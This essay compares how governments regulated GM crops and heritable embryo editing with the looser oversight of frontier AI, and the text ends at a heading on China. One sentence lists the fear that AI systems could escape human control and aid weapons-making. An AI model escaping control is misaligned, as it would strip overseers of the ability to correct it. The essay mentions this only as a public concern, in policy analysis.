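# Why biotechnology met precautionary regulation and advanced AI largely did not

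## What counts as precautionary regulation, and the three technologies compared

Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, and requires its developer to prove it safe. Governments have regulated much of biotechnology this way since about 1990. European officials held back genetically modified crops for years, and most countries with a policy on the matter forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Advanced artificial intelligence reached more than a billion users under few such rules, though governments began to tighten control of it in 2026. Scholars disagree about why governments treated the technologies differently.

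The European Union took three years and three months to authorise food and animal feed made from a new herbicide-tolerant maize. The seed company Corteva applied on 10 March 2023. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses such applications, concluded on 30 October 2025 that the plant was as safe as ordinary maize, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, authorised it on 29 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1443 of 29 June 2026* (2026) sets out this history, objects to the decision and asks the Commission to repeal it. Members passed the resolution by 417 votes to 167.

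The case was not unusually slow. Corteva applied for approval of another maize in January 2023 and received it in September 2025, according to ISAAA's *EU Authorizes Use of GM Maize DP51291 for Food and Feed* (2025). The approval lasts ten years and requires sellers to label the products. It covers only imports, so European farmers still may not grow the plant, as Seed World reported in *EU Approves One GMO Maize for Food and Feed* (2025).

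On 8 October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced GPT-6, a new model for everyday conversation. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, paying users began to receive it first, free users were due to follow the next day, and OpenAI said the service had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, went to selected organisations first and to all paying users over the following days. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI staged this release because Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in a safety policy the company had written itself.

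The two timelines start at different points, Corteva's with an application and OpenAI's with a public announcement, and both firms had already spent a long time on development. But officials then kept Corteva's finished maize off the market for more than three years, and GPT-6 faced no delay on that scale.

### The three technologies

A transgenic crop, commonly known as a GMO or GM crop, is a plant that breeders have modified in the laboratory by adding genetic material from another species. They usually insert the new gene using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants, or by shooting it into plant cells on tiny metal particles. They then grow a whole plant from a cell that has taken up the gene. The Corteva maize combines three modified lines. One of them, NK603, contains a bacterial gene that lets the plant survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the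 whole field and kill only the weeds.

Critics have feared that genetically modified plants would harm the people who eat them or spread their genes to wild relatives. Members of the European Parliament objected more specifically that EFSA had not required long-term toxicology studies or examined how the maize might interact with pesticide residues, and that herbicide-tolerant crops lead farmers to use more herbicide. They also thought it unfair to allow imports that do not meet the standards European farmers must meet.

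Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR, a cutting protein paired with a short guide molecule that leads it to a chosen stretch of DNA. The edit is made when the cell repairs the cut. Doctors also edit the blood or liver cells of living patients, but patients don't pass those changes to their children, and the practice raises much less alarm. With embryos, people fear that the protein will cut in the wrong place and that children and grandchildren who never agreed to the risk will inherit the mistake. Many also fear that, even if the editing works, parents will use it to choose their children's traits and so revive eugenics.

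Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. A developer trains a very large network on text, code and images, and the same model can then draft a letter, write software or discuss a diagnosis. People fear that these systems will eliminate jobs, produce convincing falsehoods, help people build weapons, or escape human control. The most concrete fear at present is cyberattacks. OpenAI reported on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

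### The precautionary principle

Several official texts state the idea behind precautionary rules. Lawyers most often cite Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The commitment is modest, since it applies only to such threats and to cost-effective measures, and it places no burden of proof on companies.

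The EU's treaty named the precautionary principle without defining it, and only in connection with the environment. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended it to human, animal and plant health and set two conditions for its use. Someone must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and a scientific evaluation must have been unable to settle the size of the risk. Officials who then decide to act must keep the measure proportionate, treat comparable cases alike, weigh the benefits and costs of acting against those of doing nothing, and review the measure when new evidence arrives, and they must not aim at zero risk. Doing nothing is also a legitimate response, as is funding research. Two officials could follow this guidance faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same crop, and the Commission more or less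 conceded this when it called the acceptable level of risk a political judgement.

The Commission was clearer about the burden of proof. A country that requires approval before sale treats a product as dangerous until the business shows scientifically that it is safe. Europe handles medicines, pesticides and food additives this way. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, and the Commission declined to make putting the burden on businesses a general rule. Europe's treatment of the maize is therefore an exception to its ordinary practice, and needs explaining at least as much as its treatment of the chatbot.

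Lawyers distinguish a weak version of the precautionary principle, roughly the Rio Declaration's, in which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, from a strong version, in which nobody may release a product until its developer has proved it safe. There are positions in between, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a four-step scale from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. At the first and mildest step, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. At the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. At the third, they require the best available technology unless the developer shows that there is no appreciable risk. At the fourth, they prohibit the activity unless the developer shows the same.

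Campaigners have tended to want the strictest forms of precaution. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, declared in 1998 that the proponent of a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, went further at a 2002 US Senate subcommittee hearing on human cloning and genetic modification. He said that when an activity poses an uncertain risk of significant damage, decision-makers should prevent it until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

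### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts the weak version as a truism but objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including inaction. The strong version requires officials to regulate whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment passes some low threshold of plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation can itself create such risks, by depriving people of something that would have saved their lives or by pushing them towards a substitute with other dangers, so the principle forbids regulation too.

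In Sunstein's examples, slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from them, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. For GM food he points to golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. If such crops might prevent deaths in poor countries, blocking them also puts people's health at risk. Sunstein argues only that the strong principle gives no guidance on what to do, not that the benefits of GM food outweigh its risks. He thinks people feel guided by it because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

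The philosopher Martin Peterson made a related objection from decision theory. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, he argued that the principle conflicts with other well-established requirements on rational choice. In his view, it might guide what people believe about a risk, but it could not determine which action they should take.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Sachs, also a law professor, replied that Sunstein had chosen an extreme version of the principle to refute. Sachs proposes a presumption in favour of regulation when a threat is serious, which the developer can overcome with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A warning or a limit on use may be enough for the time being, so the measure need not be a ban. Legislators can weigh trade-offs when writing the statute, and can even require the applicant to show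 that benefits exceed costs. The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews new drugs on this basis.

Sachs also argued that the alternative to precaution can paralyze regulators too. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" and compare a range of alternatives before it could restrict a chemical, and it had failed to get even asbestos off the market.

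Sachs is more convincing than Sunstein on whether the strong principle is incoherent. Drug licensing is slow and costly, and critics can reasonably say that it leads to deaths, but it does produce decisions. Sachs concedes, though, that the strong principle should not govern every risk, and he leaves legislators to choose where it applies. This is consistent with an important part of Sunstein's argument, that countries are cautious selectively. Sunstein observed in 2003 that Europe had been stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. If legislators choose where the principle applies, the principle cannot explain why they applied it to maize and embryos but not to chatbots.

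### Five questions for any regime

Because "precaution" covers so much, it helps to compare regimes on narrower questions.

1. Must the developer obtain approval before release? This is pre-market authorisation. A company that staggers its own launch has not met it, and neither has one that merely notifies an official who has no power to refuse.
2. Who bears the burden of proof? Usually the applicant does where approval is compulsory, but a statute can also let officials refuse only if they can show a danger. A great deal depends on what the applicant has to show, since "no appreciable risk" is much harder to prove than "benefits exceed costs".
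3. Does the process or the product trigger the rule? Some rules apply because of how someone made a thing, others because of what the finished thing is or does.
4. Does the law ban any use outright? A ban differs from an approval requirement because no evidence from the developer can lift it. Most national policies on heritable genome editing take this form.
5. Must the seller label the product? Labelling is the mildest of the five, as it leaves the choice to the buyer. Sunstein reads the dispute over GM labels as a dispute about a version of the precautionary principle that demands only disclosure.

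A country may be strict on one question and relaxed on another. The answers describe the law as written, but officials can stop granting approvals without any law that orders them to, as happened with transgenic crops in Europe.

### Why the trigger matters

Breeders can make rapeseed survive a weedkiller by adding a gene from a bacterium, or by exposing plant cells to a chemical that causes random mutations and keeping the ones that survive the spray. A process-based rule aimed at gene transfer requires special approval only for the first kind of plant, whereas under a product-based rule regulators would ask the same questions about both. Members of the European Parliament objected to Corteva's maize partly because farmers would spray more herbicide on it, and that worry also applies to the mutated rapeseed.

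In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission told officials not to treat products differently "in an arbitrary manner" on the basis of how they were made. Whether a process-based rule is arbitrary depends on whether the technique indicates danger. Drew Kershen and Henry Miller, two American critics of GM regulation, argued in 2015 that the use of molecular techniques does not. They wrote that scientific bodies had repeatedly found that these techniques carry no unique risks, and that the US National Research Council had concluded in 1989 that they are more precise and predictable than older ones.

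Stirling, Glover and Millstone (2015), in *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, disputed this. They denied that scientists agree, and pointed to a statement to that effect signed by more than 300 researchers. They accused the biotechnology companies of calling the technique radically new when they want patents and ordinary when they want light regulation. They insisted that only testing can establish whether a particular product is safe.

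Not all of this supports a process-based rule. The signatures are evidence of dissent more than of danger, and an invention can be new enough for a patent without being hazardous. The demand for testing is the strongest of the three points, but it supports testing any novel crop, however the breeder made it. The same is true of the most striking example, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British officials assumed for years that it was as harmless to people as the sheep disease scrapie. By June 2014 it had killed 177 Britons, and the failure to take measures that would have cost about £20 million eventually cost the government more than £20 billion. BSE is a powerful case for acting early, but a rule triggered by genetic engineering would have missed it because nobody had engineered a gene.

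Process-based rules matter for the comparison with AI because they cover an entire technology from the first product onwards, before anyone has evidence about that product. They also give the public a single category, the GMO, to support or oppose. Rules on embryos also tend to apply to the act of editing, whichever gene the clinician wants to change. Rules for software have more often depended on its use. A program that reads X-rays needs clearance as a medical device, while a general chatbot that will discuss the same X-ray fits no such category. Legislators who want to cover frontier models as a class have to find some other trigger, such as the computing power used in training, which is again a process test.

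The contrast has several main explanations. Some psychologists hold that people want strict control of hazards that seem dreadful and unfamiliar to them, as biotechnology did. Others think that biotechnology offends people's sense of what is natural, so they want it prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Researchers who study cultural worldviews argue that people fear technologies that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Many political scientists instead emphasise institutions, commercial interests and the timing of scandals such as BSE. Sceptics argue that the contrast is overstated, because some governments have treated biotechnology leniently and AI is already subject to more law than people suppose.

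## How governments regulated transgenic crops and embryo editing

Scientists imposed the first restrictions on genetic engineering themselves. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No such experiment had hurt anyone, but the signatories worried that *E. coli*, the usual laboratory host, might carry the new genes outside the lab because it also lives in the human gut. The pause had no legal force, though researchers appear to have kept to it.

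About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA experiments could resume. They agreed that containment should match the estimated danger, with riskier experiments requiring sealed laboratories and bacterial strains too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments were to be postponed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976 and added a ban on releasing engineered organisms outdoors. It could enforce the guidelines only by withdrawing funding, so private companies were free to ignore them. Congress considered bills to cover companies in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and the NIH soon began to relax the guidelines as the feared hazards failed to appear.

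Asilomar has become the standard example of caution before harm, but its scope was narrow. The participants discussed laboratory accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and none of them was trying to bring a crop to market. Governments wrote the rules for crops a decade later, and the American and European rules differed greatly.

### The American framework

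By the mid-1980s companies wanted to test engineered organisms in open fields. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It created no new law, and rested on the premise that existing statutes were adequate and that danger depends on the product, not on the technique used to make it. The framework divided products among three agencies by use. The Department of Agriculture regulated plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food.

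A company developing maize that makes its own insecticide therefore deals with all three agencies. The Department of Agriculture authorises field trials. If the company later petitions to have the maize released from the department's control, the department decides whether the plant is unlikely to be a pest. The Environmental Protection Agency registers the insecticide much as it would register a spray. Since 1992, the FDA has treated food from new plant varieties like any other food, which leaves the company responsible for its safety. Companies normally consult the FDA before they sell, but they are not required to.

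American officials required approval for many GM crops before farmers could plant them, so the United States did not leave the technology unregulated. Approvals came much faster than in Europe, and the food itself did not need approval.

The framework depended on technique more than its premise suggests. Under 1987 rules, the Department of Agriculture reviewed a plant if its developer had used DNA from a listed plant pest. The list included the soil bacterium that breeders use to carry genes into plants. A developer who shot the same gene in on metal particles, using no pest DNA, could avoid the review. In 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania State University researcher that a mushroom edited with CRISPR to resist browning needed no review. In 2020 the department tried to replace the plant-pest test with a rule that exempted changes a conventional breeder could have made, but a federal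 court in California struck down the new rule in December 2024 and the old test returned.

In July 2016, thirty years after the federal framework for biotechnology, Congress set a national standard for labelling GM food that overrode Vermont's. Vermont's law had taken effect on 1 July, and food companies did not want to print different labels for different states. Since 2022 sellers have had to disclose "bioengineered" food, though they may use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture's 2018 rules exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, in which no altered DNA can be detected, and these make up a large share of the GM ingredients Americans eat.

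### Europe writes a law for the technique

Europe made the opposite choice in Directive 90/220 of 23 April 1990, which applied to genetically modified organisms as a class. Nobody could release one without official consent. A company applied in one country, and if other governments objected, national representatives and the European Commission decided for the whole Community. Under Article 16, a government could provisionally restrict an approved product at home if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

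The system worked for a few years. In 1998 regulators approved MON 810, a maize that makes an insecticidal protein from a soil bacterium. Approvals stopped after October of that year. In June 1999, after several years of food scares and protests, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until Europe had rules on labelling and tracing.

No law ordered this halt. The directive stayed in force, and companies went on applying. Argentina, Canada and the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and the European Community denied before the WTO that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 the WTO panel reported that the Community had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US trade representative's case record, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.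 The panel called the moratorium general because it covered every pending application, and de facto because no one had formally adopted it. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) summarises the panel's finding that the five governments, the Commission or both had maintained the moratorium through their actions and omissions.

The ruling was narrower than the defeat for the precautionary principle that people often describe. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications before it. It treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone final decisions, and did not find that the Community had broken the trade rules that require scientific evidence for health measures. It did find that six governments, listed by USTR as Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, had broken those rules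 with their national bans under Article 16, because there was enough evidence to assess the risks of the banned products and none of the six had based its ban on a proper assessment. A government could thus still demand proof of safety before sale, but had to give an answer once it received the proof.

The consequences were slight. The parties agreed on a deadline for compliance and extended it several times. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but agreed a month later to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the case as pending.

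Meanwhile the EU had rewritten its law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 directive, with the European Parliament's summary recording that France and Italy abstained. It names the precautionary principle in its first article, and its main provisions still govern transgenic crops:

- A GMO is any organism except a human being whose genetic material someone has changed in a way that mating or natural recombination would not produce. Older techniques with a long safety record, such as mutation by chemicals or radiation, are exempt.
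- The applicant carries out the risk assessment and tests the organism in stages, each larger and less contained than the one before.
- Officials may consent only when satisfied that the release will be safe. The first consent runs for a fixed period.
- After approval, the company monitors for delayed or unforeseen effects, and a label or accompanying document states that the product contains GMOs.

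This comes close to the strictest step on the four-step scale that Sunstein borrowed from Stewart. The Commission's guidance had treated this burden of proof as an exception, but the directive made it the rule for this one technique.

Two regulations of September 2003 completed the system. They moved applications for food and feed to a central procedure in which EFSA assessed the science, and they extended labels to any food made from a GM crop, including oil with no altered DNA left in it. Food needs no label if accidental GM traces make up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed are also exempt, and Europeans consume most of the GM crops they import in this form. The labelling rules took effect in April 2004. In May the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import, which ended the moratorium, at least for food.

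### One approval from start to finish

Corteva's maize DP51291, which was approved in September 2025, shows which parts of the approval process take the most time. The plant makes a bacterial toxin that kills the corn rootworm, and it tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP51291* (2025).

1. **Application, 27 January 2023.** Corteva submitted its file to the Dutch authorities, asking to sell food and feed from the maize but not to let Europeans grow it. The supporting field trials had taken place in the United States and Canada in 2021.
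2. **Scientific opinion, 2 October 2024.** EFSA aims to finish such opinions in six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks the company for more data. This one took twenty months.
3. **First vote, 13 June 2025.** A committee of national officials considered the Commission's draft approval. A decision either way needs a qualified majority, meaning 55 per cent of the countries with 65 per cent of the population. Neither side had one.
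4. **Appeal, 15 July 2025.** A second committee voted and again reached no decision.
5. **Authorisation, 22 September 2025.** With the governments deadlocked, the Commission approved the maize itself.
6. **Objection, 8 October 2025.** The European Parliament passed a resolution against the approval, which does not bind the Commission.

EFSA's assessment took most of the two years and eight months, and the political process took nearly a year after the scientists had finished. This was not unusual. Parliament had passed 36 objections to GMOs in its 2014–19 term, 38 in the next, and already 11 in the current one.

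The deadlock leaves the Commission making decisions that few politicians want to defend. In a statement quoted in Seed World's *After the NGT Regulation, Time to Rationalise the GMO Directive*, the Commission says it is legally obliged to decide when governments cannot. The European Parliament replies that nothing obliges the Commission to decide in the company's favour. Parliament is right about the text, since the 2003 regulation lets the Commission weigh "other legitimate factors" besides the science. But if the Commission routinely refused products that EFSA had cleared, it would invite a second WTO case. Parliament's complaint about inconsistency was stronger. EU approval of glufosinate lapsed in 2018, so the authorisation admits grain from fields that may be treated with a weedkiller European farmers cannot use.

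The cost is harder to estimate because companies prepare one body of data for many countries. The consultancy AgbioInvestor surveyed the largest seed companies in 2022 and estimated that bringing a new GM trait to market took sixteen and a half years and cost about $115 million, more than a third of which was spent on regulation worldwide. An industry association paid for the survey, and the companies had a strong incentive to overstate their costs. Even a much lower cost would shut out most universities and small breeders, who could not recover it from a minor crop.

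Permission to grow a GM crop in Europe has been far harder to get than permission to import one, and for cultivation something like the moratorium continued long after 2004. Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell European farmers an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed the crop, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not approve it.

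In March 2015, Directive 2015/412 made it legal for EU governments to refuse a transgenic crop nationally. A government can ask for the crop's approval to exclude its territory, without giving a reason. If the company refuses, the government can impose its own ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. By that October, seventeen countries and four regions had used these powers. The opt-out is unusual as a precaution because a government need not claim that the crop is dangerous, and its reasons must not contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risk.

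American farmers planted 71.5 million hectares of GM crops in 2019, by ISAAA's count. Spain and Portugal, the only EU countries growing any, planted about 112,000 hectares, all of it MON 810. The American area was more than 600 times larger. Much of that gap is due to regulation, but Europe also grows less maize, soya and cotton than the United States and has fewer of the pests these crops were engineered to resist.

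### Gene-edited plants and the 2026 regulation

The European definition of a GMO was hard to apply to plants edited with CRISPR. A breeder can use CRISPR to change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without leaving any foreign DNA behind, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, went to court over whether France could exempt plants made by such methods, and on 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they were GMOs. Only the older mutation techniques stayed exempt, so a plant with one deliberate change needed full GMO authorisation, while a plant with thousands of random changes caused by radiation did not.

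The ruling followed the directive's wording closely but was difficult to enforce, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence. The Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the GMO law was no longer fit for regulating these plants, and it proposed a replacement in July 2023. Parliament gave the replacement final approval on 17 June 2026.

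The new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders could cross with it. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, because legislators thought the foreign genes might bring specific risks and saw no need to change the existing rules.

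The regulation sorts the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, as defined by limits on their genetic changes, and category 2 contains the rest. In a category 1 plant made by mutagenesis, each edit may replace or insert at most 20 letters of DNA but may delete any number, and a single protein-coding sequence may contain no more than three edits. A gene inserted from a relative the plant can be crossed with must be in one continuous piece. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the result already occurs in the breeders' gene pool. The whole plant may have up to 20 modifications for each copy of its basic chromosome set, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have up to 120.

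| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the breeder must show | The changes are within the limits and confer no excluded trait | The plant is safe, with data adapted to the case | The plant is safe |
| Time for officials | 30 working days for EFSA, then 30 for the Commission to prepare a decision | Six months for EFSA's opinion, longer if it needs more data, then a vote | A target of six months for EFSA's opinion, longer if it needs more data, then a vote |
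| Label on food | None for gene editing | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" | As a GMO | As a GMO |
| Can a country opt out of cultivation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming? | No | No | No |

Category 1 plants still need a form of pre-market authorisation, since a breeder must get an official declaration before planting a field trial or selling the product. But officials check what kind of plant it is without asking for proof that it is safe. Category 2 plants get smaller concessions. For example, officials may waive monitoring, and once renewed, an approval normally has no expiry date.

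Herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide disqualify a plant from category 1, however small the edit. These two traits dominate the existing GM crop market. Breeders who want the easier route will have to work on other traits, such as drought resistance or low gluten in wheat, which the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) mentions.

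According to EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*, the law marks a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how they were made. The shift is only partial. The limits on edits concern the finished plant, but the herbicide exclusion applies only to plants made with the new techniques. Rapeseed that a breeder makes herbicide-tolerant with CRISPR therefore needs a GMO authorisation, while rapeseed with the identical mutation induced by a chemical does not. The European Parliament and Council justify the exclusion by the danger of resistant weeds and heavier spraying, even though they say this danger arises "regardless of the breeding technique".

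According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, nearly ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. England, no longer in the EU, put its own lighter rules for such plants into effect in November 2025.

### Bans on heritable genome editing

Most governments banned embryo editing rather than setting up a process to approve it, and several did so long before it was possible. In 1990, Germany made it a crime to alter the genes of human reproductive cells or to use altered ones for fertilisation.

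The most important international text is the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows interventions on the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor may therefore edit a patient's blood cells but not an embryo that will become a child, even to remove a fatal disease. The convention predates the use of CRISPR as an editing tool by fifteen years. It binds only the roughly thirty countries that have ratified it. Germany, which has its own stricter law, and the United Kingdom have not signed.

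British law forbids clinics to implant an embryo with edited DNA but allows laboratories to edit embryos under licence. Since 2015 it has allowed one heritable change. Women at risk of passing on disease through their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, may have a child with healthy mitochondria from a donor. A daughter born this way can pass the donated mitochondria on to her own children. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025. Parliament debated this one well-defined treatment before allowing it and required a regulator to license each case, which is roughly how governments handle new medicines.

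#### The American spending rider

The United States has no statute against heritable editing, but a budget condition bans it in practice. An edited embryo intended for a pregnancy counts as a biological product, so a clinic needs the FDA's permission to test it in people. In December 2015 Congress attached a condition to the agency's annual budget that forbids it to spend money on acknowledging any such application. The law treats the application as never received, so the trial cannot go ahead. The condition also blocks mitochondrial donation, which most members of Congress probably did not intend.

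A spending condition expires with the budget that contains it. Congress has renewed this one every year, including for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Stopgap budgets usually carry such conditions forward, but a full-year law for 2027 that omitted this one would end it without a separate vote on embryo editing. The FDA could then consider an application, but could still refuse it.

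The rider does not apply to laboratory research. Since 1996, a separate condition has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so American scientists who edit embryos rely on private donors and companies. Unlike in Britain, no national licensing body supervises their work.

#### He Jiankui and China's criminal law

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep such fathers from infecting their children, so no medical need justified the risk. The edit also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third edited child was born in 2019.

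China had forbidden this kind of work in ministry guidelines since 2003, but the guidelines specified no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. On 1 March 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the most serious.

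The rules failed to prevent the births of gene-edited babies in He Jiankui's experiment, for which he had reportedly used a forged ethics approval. But the rules he broke were among the weaker kind, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment since China made it a crime.

#### How many countries forbid it

The best count of national policies on embryo editing comes from Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020). *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* covered 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those 96, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Governments were more divided on laboratory research with edited embryos. 23 prohibited it, 11 expressly allowed it, and most had no specific policy.

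These figures support the claim that most countries with a policy forbid heritable editing, but they are weaker evidence about enforcement. Baylis and colleagues counted guidelines, codes and treaties as well as statutes, and China's experience shows that a guideline may carry little threat of punishment. They found no prohibition in 31 of the 106 countries. A clinic could set up in one of those countries, much as patients already travel for fertility treatments that are illegal at home.

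Rules on heritable embryo editing have changed little since 2020. China used criminal law to strengthen an existing ban. South Africa seemed to relax its rules when its 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for work on heritable editing. Critics read the guidelines as the first official permission anywhere, while others pointed out that a 2003 South African statute still appeared to forbid such editing.

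### Pressure on the bans

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They argued that the technique was not safe enough to use and lacked a convincing medical purpose, since most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The organisations also had an interest of their own, because their members develop gene therapies for living patients and a disaster with an edited baby could damage that whole field. Although 75 countries already prohibit heritable editing, the organisations were concerned about the places that do not and about investors who had begun to take an interest.

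A year later, a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli edited human zygotes, which are single-cell embryos (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The team used base editing, a form of CRISPR that converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. That cut is the most dangerous step in ordinary CRISPR. Egli's group had reported in 2020 that embryos often lost all or a large part of a chromosome after such a cut. In the new experiment, the team edited two sites in the genome to test whether base editing could avoid this damage. They did not attempt a treatment, and no one implanted the embryos.

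The experiment was legal, and it produced the sort of evidence a regulator would want before considering any clinical use. But Alexis Komor, a chemist who helped invent base editing, told *Scientific American* that it might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers and called it a gateway to enhancement. Komor also pointed to the lack of strict oversight in the United States. Tangermann reports that the research was supported by Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for couples using IVF and has drawn criticism for its claims about what the screening can predict.

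Other companies intend to edit embryos themselves. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. It has said that it will not attempt a pregnancy until research establishes safety. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and that the company had looked at working in countries with looser rules. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Cathy Tie's New York company, Origin Genomics, is testing its technology on cells and wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

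Applicants for new drugs have to prove much the same thing. Under an approval system, Origin would get a licence if its data were good enough, as Corteva got approval for its maize. But Article 13 has no provision for considering evidence of safety, and while the rider remains in force, the FDA is not even allowed to acknowledge receiving any from Origin.

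## How governments have regulated frontier AI

AI researchers also began by writing rules for themselves. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, brought a group of them together at Asilomar, where biologists had met to discuss recombinant DNA in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles, including that rival teams should not cut corners on safety. The NIH had soon made the biologists' rules a condition of its funding, but the AI principles specified no tests and prohibited no experiments, and no funder or regulator made them binding.

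In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused and no government ordered one to. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Scientists who would have done the experiments themselves wrote the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, whereas few who signed the 2023 letter ran a laboratory that could train such a model.

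In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, each promising to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable and not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages under a policy of this kind. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the policy. If it breaks its promise, it risks embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it deceived its customers, but the promise gives no official the power to stop a release.

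### China's registration of public AI services

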